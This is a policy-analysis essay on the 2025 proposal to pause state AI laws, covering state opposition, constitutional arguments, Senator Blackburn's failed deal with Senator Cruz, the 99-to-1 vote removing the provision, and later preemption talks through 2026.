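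Guffey was concerned about children. His 17-year-old son died by suicide after an extortionist targeted him on Instagram, and Guffey later sponsored a South Carolina law against online sexual extortion. The moratorium probably would not have affected that law, because extortion is a crime whatever technology the offender uses. But Guffey also cited a Florida teenager who died by suicide after heavy use of an AI companion. A state bound by the moratorium could not have enforced a law on companion chatbots, because such a law would have regulated AI directly. Guffey said that if the provision passed, he would write AI regulations "just to challenge it in court".

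State Senator Barry Usher of Montana called tying broadband money to AI policy "just the wrong way" for the federal government to control the states. Montana needed its BEAD grant to bring internet access to remote areas. Ohio State Senator Louis Blessing blamed the technology industry, which he said did "not want to be regulated. Full stop." Republicans in Cruz's own state also objected. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Angela Paxton, the state senator who had warned about deepfakes of children, called the provision "federal overreach". Texas had just enacted a broad AI law, due to take effect in 2026.

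The associations representing state and local governments defended state authority most firmly. On 24 June the executive committee of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), led by Utah state senator Wayne Harper as president, urged the Senate to reject both the moratorium and its link to BEAD. It asked Congress to work with the states "without coercion or federal overreach" (NCSL, 2025).

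Two days later, six more associations wrote to the leaders of both chambers on behalf of the 50 states, 3,069 counties and 19,000 cities. They included the National Association of Counties, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and the association of state chief information officers, NASCIO (2025), which published the letter. They objected that the funding condition would penalize rural communities that needed broadband for telemedicine and distance learning. They also asked Congress to oppose "any future attempts to preempt" state and local AI policy. Blackburn disagreed with them on this last point, since she wanted a federal law that would preempt such policy.

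### State authority against interstate commerce

Supporters of the moratorium replied that AI is a national business, and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group, called AI "plainly interstate commerce" and compared the moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act. That 1998 act was a useful precedent because it barred states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax in its place. Thierer argued in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that state proposals were interfering with "interstate algorithmic commerce".

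AI models cross state lines, but many of the laws at stake deal with local matters, such as rents in Minneapolis or advertisements in a Washington election. That supports Watson's point that states have their own interest in regulating AI. Congress may still be able to override these laws, because its power over commerce extends to many local activities that affect the national market.

The legislators' constitutional argument depended on a narrower rule, that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The rule comes from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court applied it to strike down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports gambling, because Congress had only told the states what they could not do and had not banned the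 gambling itself.

According to Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025), the House ban had the same defect. It neither regulated AI companies nor expressly gave them rights, and there was no federal system of AI regulation for it to support.

Riggs, a Yale law student, reached the opposite conclusion in *Moratoria After Murphy*, though he thought broad preemption without a federal standard was a bad idea. He pointed out that the *Murphy* Court had approved the Airline Deregulation Act, which also tells states what laws they may not "enact or enforce". The Court read those words as giving airlines a right to operate free of certain state laws. A moratorium could likewise give AI companies a right not to be subject to state AI laws. Just Security answered that the airline act was part of a comprehensive federal scheme, but Riggs found no Supreme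 Court decision that had invalidated an express preemption clause for lack of one.

Riggs has the better argument, because the House ban closely matched the wording of a law the Court had accepted. But his reading would have created a problem for Cruz, because if subsection (q) of the 5 June text gave companies enforceable rights, it was harder to defend as a term of a grant. Arnold and Bullock raised that objection under the Byrd Rule.

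Cruz's 25 June revision largely avoided the Tenth Amendment problem because it bound only states that received money. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it does not coerce the states into accepting them, as Just Security acknowledged. In *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) of the Heritage Foundation doubted that the states' consent would be "truly voluntary" if the Commerce Department could take back money already promised and release it on new terms. They also argued that the terms of a grant must be clear.

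The sums make coercion hard to prove, at least for large states. By their figures, California's BEAD award was $1.9 billion against an annual budget of about $327 billion, and New York's was $664.6 million against about $254 billion, both well under 1%. States stood to lose more than a tenth of their budgets under the Medicaid condition that the Supreme Court found coercive in 2012. The demand for clarity was a better objection to Cruz's text, since he and Cantwell disagreed about which money it put at risk.

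Companies could also ask courts to strike down state laws that disrupted national commerce, even if Congress had not acted. Farlow, in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, thought a patchwork of AI rules might be burdensome enough to fail in court. He may have been too confident, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business in other states. But a company could at least have challenged a particular law without Congress suspending nearly all state AI laws.

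The interstate-commerce argument was therefore a good answer to Balderree's claim that the Constitution forbade the moratorium, particularly in Cruz's revised form. It did not address the objection from Blackburn and Brown, who accepted that Congress could override the states but wanted it to write protections first. Cruz said in September 2025 that "Congress should be setting the rules for interstate commerce", according to MeriTalk, but in June he had asked the states to stop enforcing their rules before Congress had set any.

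## What would Blackburn have accepted, and how did the moratorium fall?

In the last full week of June 2025, while campaigning against the moratorium, Blackburn privately offered Cruz a weaker version of it. According to Axios, which saw her proposal, the pause would have lasted two years instead of ten. It would have exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, rules on torts (wrongs for which the victim can sue), and laws on children's online safety. She did not plan to offer it as an amendment.

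Those terms would have met most of her complaint about Tennessee's laws. A singer suing the maker of software that imitated her voice could have pointed to the exemption for existing laws, without arguing that the ELVIS Act was generally applicable. If that exemption covered every state AI law already in force, as Axios' wording suggests, the pause would mainly have stopped states from enforcing new ones. But the proposal, as Axios described it, did not require Congress to pass its own protections first, which Blackburn had been demanding since May.

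Her office said that she "remains opposed to the provision" but was willing to work with Cruz. On 25 June she had sent Senate Majority Leader John Thune a letter opposing it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also signed the letter, according to people who spoke to The Texas Tribune. Axios wrote that her private offer showed the difficult position of some Republicans, who wanted to keep their states' AI laws without undermining the Trump administration or their own leaders.

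### The federal laws she wanted first

Blackburn named several bills that Congress had failed to pass, including the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she wrote with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. KOSA would make online platforms take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as mental health disorders and severe harassment, give parents access to their children's privacy settings, and let users switch to an algorithm that does not rely on data about them. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes these rules, which she later put into a larger bill. The rules partly overlap with the state limits on children's feeds that the moratorium might have overridden.

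The NO FAKES Act would do nationally much of what the ELVIS Act does in Tennessee, giving individuals a right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Anyone who distributed an unauthorized replica would be liable, as would any platform that knowingly hosted one. The COPIED Act, Cantwell's bill, would have a federal agency write standards for marking and detecting AI-generated content. It would also forbid removing the information that creators attach to their work about its origin.

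Blackburn also wanted a federal law on online privacy.

### The votes Cruz needed

Privacy Daily noted that Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so they could lose three votes and still win with the vice president breaking the tie. The Texas Tribune named four Republicans as the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If all 47 Democrats joined these four, there would be 51 votes to remove the provision. If Cruz won Blackburn back, the vote would be 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

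An agreement with Blackburn could also have gained the support of Lindsey Graham and Cynthia Lummis, who had both linked their positions to the ELVIS Act question. Steve Daines of Montana told Privacy Daily that both sides had "a good argument". Hawley looked much harder to win over, having vowed on former Trump aide Steve Bannon's podcast to get the moratorium out of the bill.

### The deal of 29 June

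Cruz and Blackburn reached an agreement on Sunday 29 June. It cut the pause to five years and named several kinds of state law as exempt, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity. It kept the link to broadband money. Blackburn had accepted a pause more than twice as long as the one she proposed, and had lost her general exemption for existing laws. She agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance KOSA, which was before his committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

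The exemptions were conditional. The clause, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, listed the favored laws as examples of generally applicable laws that "may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models and systems. At 9:55 that night, Bullock and Arnold published an analysis arguing that this condition probably canceled the exemptions Blackburn had negotiated.

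Bullock and Arnold reasoned that AI companies would bear nearly all of the ELVIS Act's burden, which would therefore be disproportionate. The Act could escape the moratorium only if the burden test applied to the last item in the list, "a body of common law", and not to publicity laws. They thought this unlikely because a comma separated the test from the list, which suggested that the test governed every item. The comma is missing from the clause as Cantwell quoted it, but they also argued that common law is general by nature and would rarely burden AI disproportionately, so a test that applied to it alone would have had almost no effect.

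A court might have rejected this reading, since judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress listed an exemption and canceled it in the same sentence. But even under this reading, the exemption would have had some effect. A singer's claim against a car dealer who advertised in her voice would probably have passed the test, but her claim against the software's maker might not have. Claims against software makers were already the part of the ELVIS Act most at risk, so Blackburn had gained very little there.

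The deal was worse for some other laws than the text it replaced, which had no burden test. Bullock and Arnold warned that state laws on facial recognition or data protection might lose their exemption under the new wording.

Opponents circulated these arguments on Monday 30 June. A coalition of more than 130 organizations wrote that many child-safety laws "burden AI systems by design", because legislators had written them in response to new problems with algorithms. The Consumer Federation of America said the two senators had made the provision "worse for the American people, and better for AI companies". Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which Cantwell's side released. EPIC agreed that the test could still catch the ELVIS Act.

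Cantwell was more worried about lawsuits already in court. Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta, for example, alleging that it had designed its platforms to addict teenagers. She expected Meta to argue that applying state law to its recommendation algorithms was an undue burden on AI. She and the coalition said that states would have to prove the burden was not undue. The clause did not assign the burden of proof, although a state that relied on an exemption would probably have had to show that it qualified. Even a weak defense could have delayed the cases, and Tennessee Attorney General Skrmetti feared the same for consumer-protection suits.

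### Withdrawal and the 99 to 1 vote

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Her spokesperson told Axios (2025) that she now supported removing the provision altogether. Opponents of the moratorium had filed an amendment that evening to remove it, and Blackburn joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins of Maine as a sponsor, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

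Collins, a Republican, was not one of the four opponents The Texas Tribune had named. With her support, the amendment could have reached 51 votes without Blackburn if every Democrat and the other three Republicans had voted for it. Blackburn's withdrawal still hurt Cruz badly, because he had rewritten the text for her and her support was the best assurance he could offer Graham and Lummis.

The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Lummis and Chuck Grassley of Iowa also voted to remove it, though both had leaned toward supporting the moratorium days earlier. The margin therefore greatly overstates how many senators had opposed the moratorium before the deal collapsed. The Senate passed the rest of the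 package the same day, 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Trump signed it on 4 July.

### Why she changed her mind

In her statement on Monday night, Blackburn said the "current language" was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA and a privacy framework. On the Senate floor the next morning, she said more bluntly, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (quoted by Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). She named the NO FAKES and COPIED Acts among the bills Congress had not passed, and said the states had acted instead.

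Others put more weight on outside pressure. *Marsha Blackburn*, Chow's (2025) profile for TIME, attributed her withdrawal to loud criticism, especially from campaigners for children's online safety. Transformer reported that advocacy groups had sent Bullock and Arnold's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Bannon and the conservative legal activist Mike Davis had also reportedly started calling Blackburn's office. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and partly blamed "outside interests" for its failure.

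Blackburn's doubts about Congress do not explain why she abandoned the deal on Monday. She had voiced them since May and still made the deal on Sunday, and Congress was just as likely to legislate a day later. The drafting flaw explains her reversal better, because Bullock and Arnold published their analysis only after the deal, and her complaint about the "current language" fits what they found. But if the wording had been her only concern, she could have asked Cruz for another draft. When Axios asked whether the two were negotiating further changes, her spokesperson answered that she wanted the provision gone.

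Pressure from allies probably explains some of that difference, though Blackburn did not say so in either statement. She had taken a political risk to protect children and musicians, and many child-safety groups were telling her that her exemptions would not work. That makes the pressure hard to separate from the drafting problem.

### Her own terms for preemption

After the vote, Blackburn began working on a federal law that would override state AI laws with her preferred protections. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws and asked officials to develop a national standard for Congress. The order also revived the link to BEAD by having officials set conditions for states to remain eligible for its money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). State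 AI laws relating to children would survive, according to *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025).

Blackburn backed the order. That month she previewed a bill to write its policy into law, and on 18 March 2026 she released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. "The president asked me to take a shot at drafting this," she told a Senate hearing, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). In her statement she praised Trump for asking Congress to set federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". She did not mention the lawsuits or the conditions on broadband money, which put pressure on states before Congress had passed any standards, the sequence she had objected to in June 2025.

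The draft contained KOSA, the text of NO FAKES and Cantwell's rules on the origin of AI-generated content. It would also require AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would keep a role for states in enforcement by letting their attorneys general sue developers over defective systems.

It is less clear how many state laws the draft would override. Biometric Update reported that it would displace "at least some" of them. Her office promises "one federal rulebook for AI" in its summary but does not list the state laws it would replace. Two days after she released the draft, the White House published its own framework, which combined broad preemption with what Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) calls "light-touch" regulation. Mike Davis, who had reportedly lobbied her as the 2025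 deal collapsed, endorsed her bill.

By June 2026 Blackburn was leading talks with the White House on a deal, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The administration would support KOSA, NO FAKES and age verification, and in exchange Congress would preempt some state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preemption would last three years. According to the James Madison Institute, her office called it "subject-matter" preemption, meaning that it would bar states from regulating particular subjects rather than AI as a whole. The institute, a free-market think tank, urged the White House to reject the deal because it thought the online-safety bills would restrict free speech.

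This was closer to what Blackburn had demanded in 2025 than her deal with Cruz had been. The three-year pause was shorter, and Congress would pass the federal protections along with it. In that deal, she had apparently settled for a better chance that Cruz would take up KOSA later.

The exchange soon ran into trouble. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved NO FAKES unanimously on 18 June, but on 29 June the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a version of KOSA without its duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). In a statement published by Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), the two senators called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". That summer Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that Blackburn's package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

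On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz did. He had voted for the bill in committee but now said it raised free speech concerns, including over satire, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cited Politico's reporting. Cruz was by then negotiating a different bill with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That bill dealt with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and it too would override state AI laws. In late September House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported. Blackburn's exchange appears to have stalled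 since then.

Tennessee elected Blackburn governor in November 2026. She defeated the Democrat Jerri Green (Associated Press, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*, 2026). She will be the first woman to hold the office, though she won less than half the vote (Bacallao, *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin*, 2026). To succeed Bill Lee, who signed the ELVIS Act, she must resign from the Senate, where she has been the chief negotiator for the exchange.
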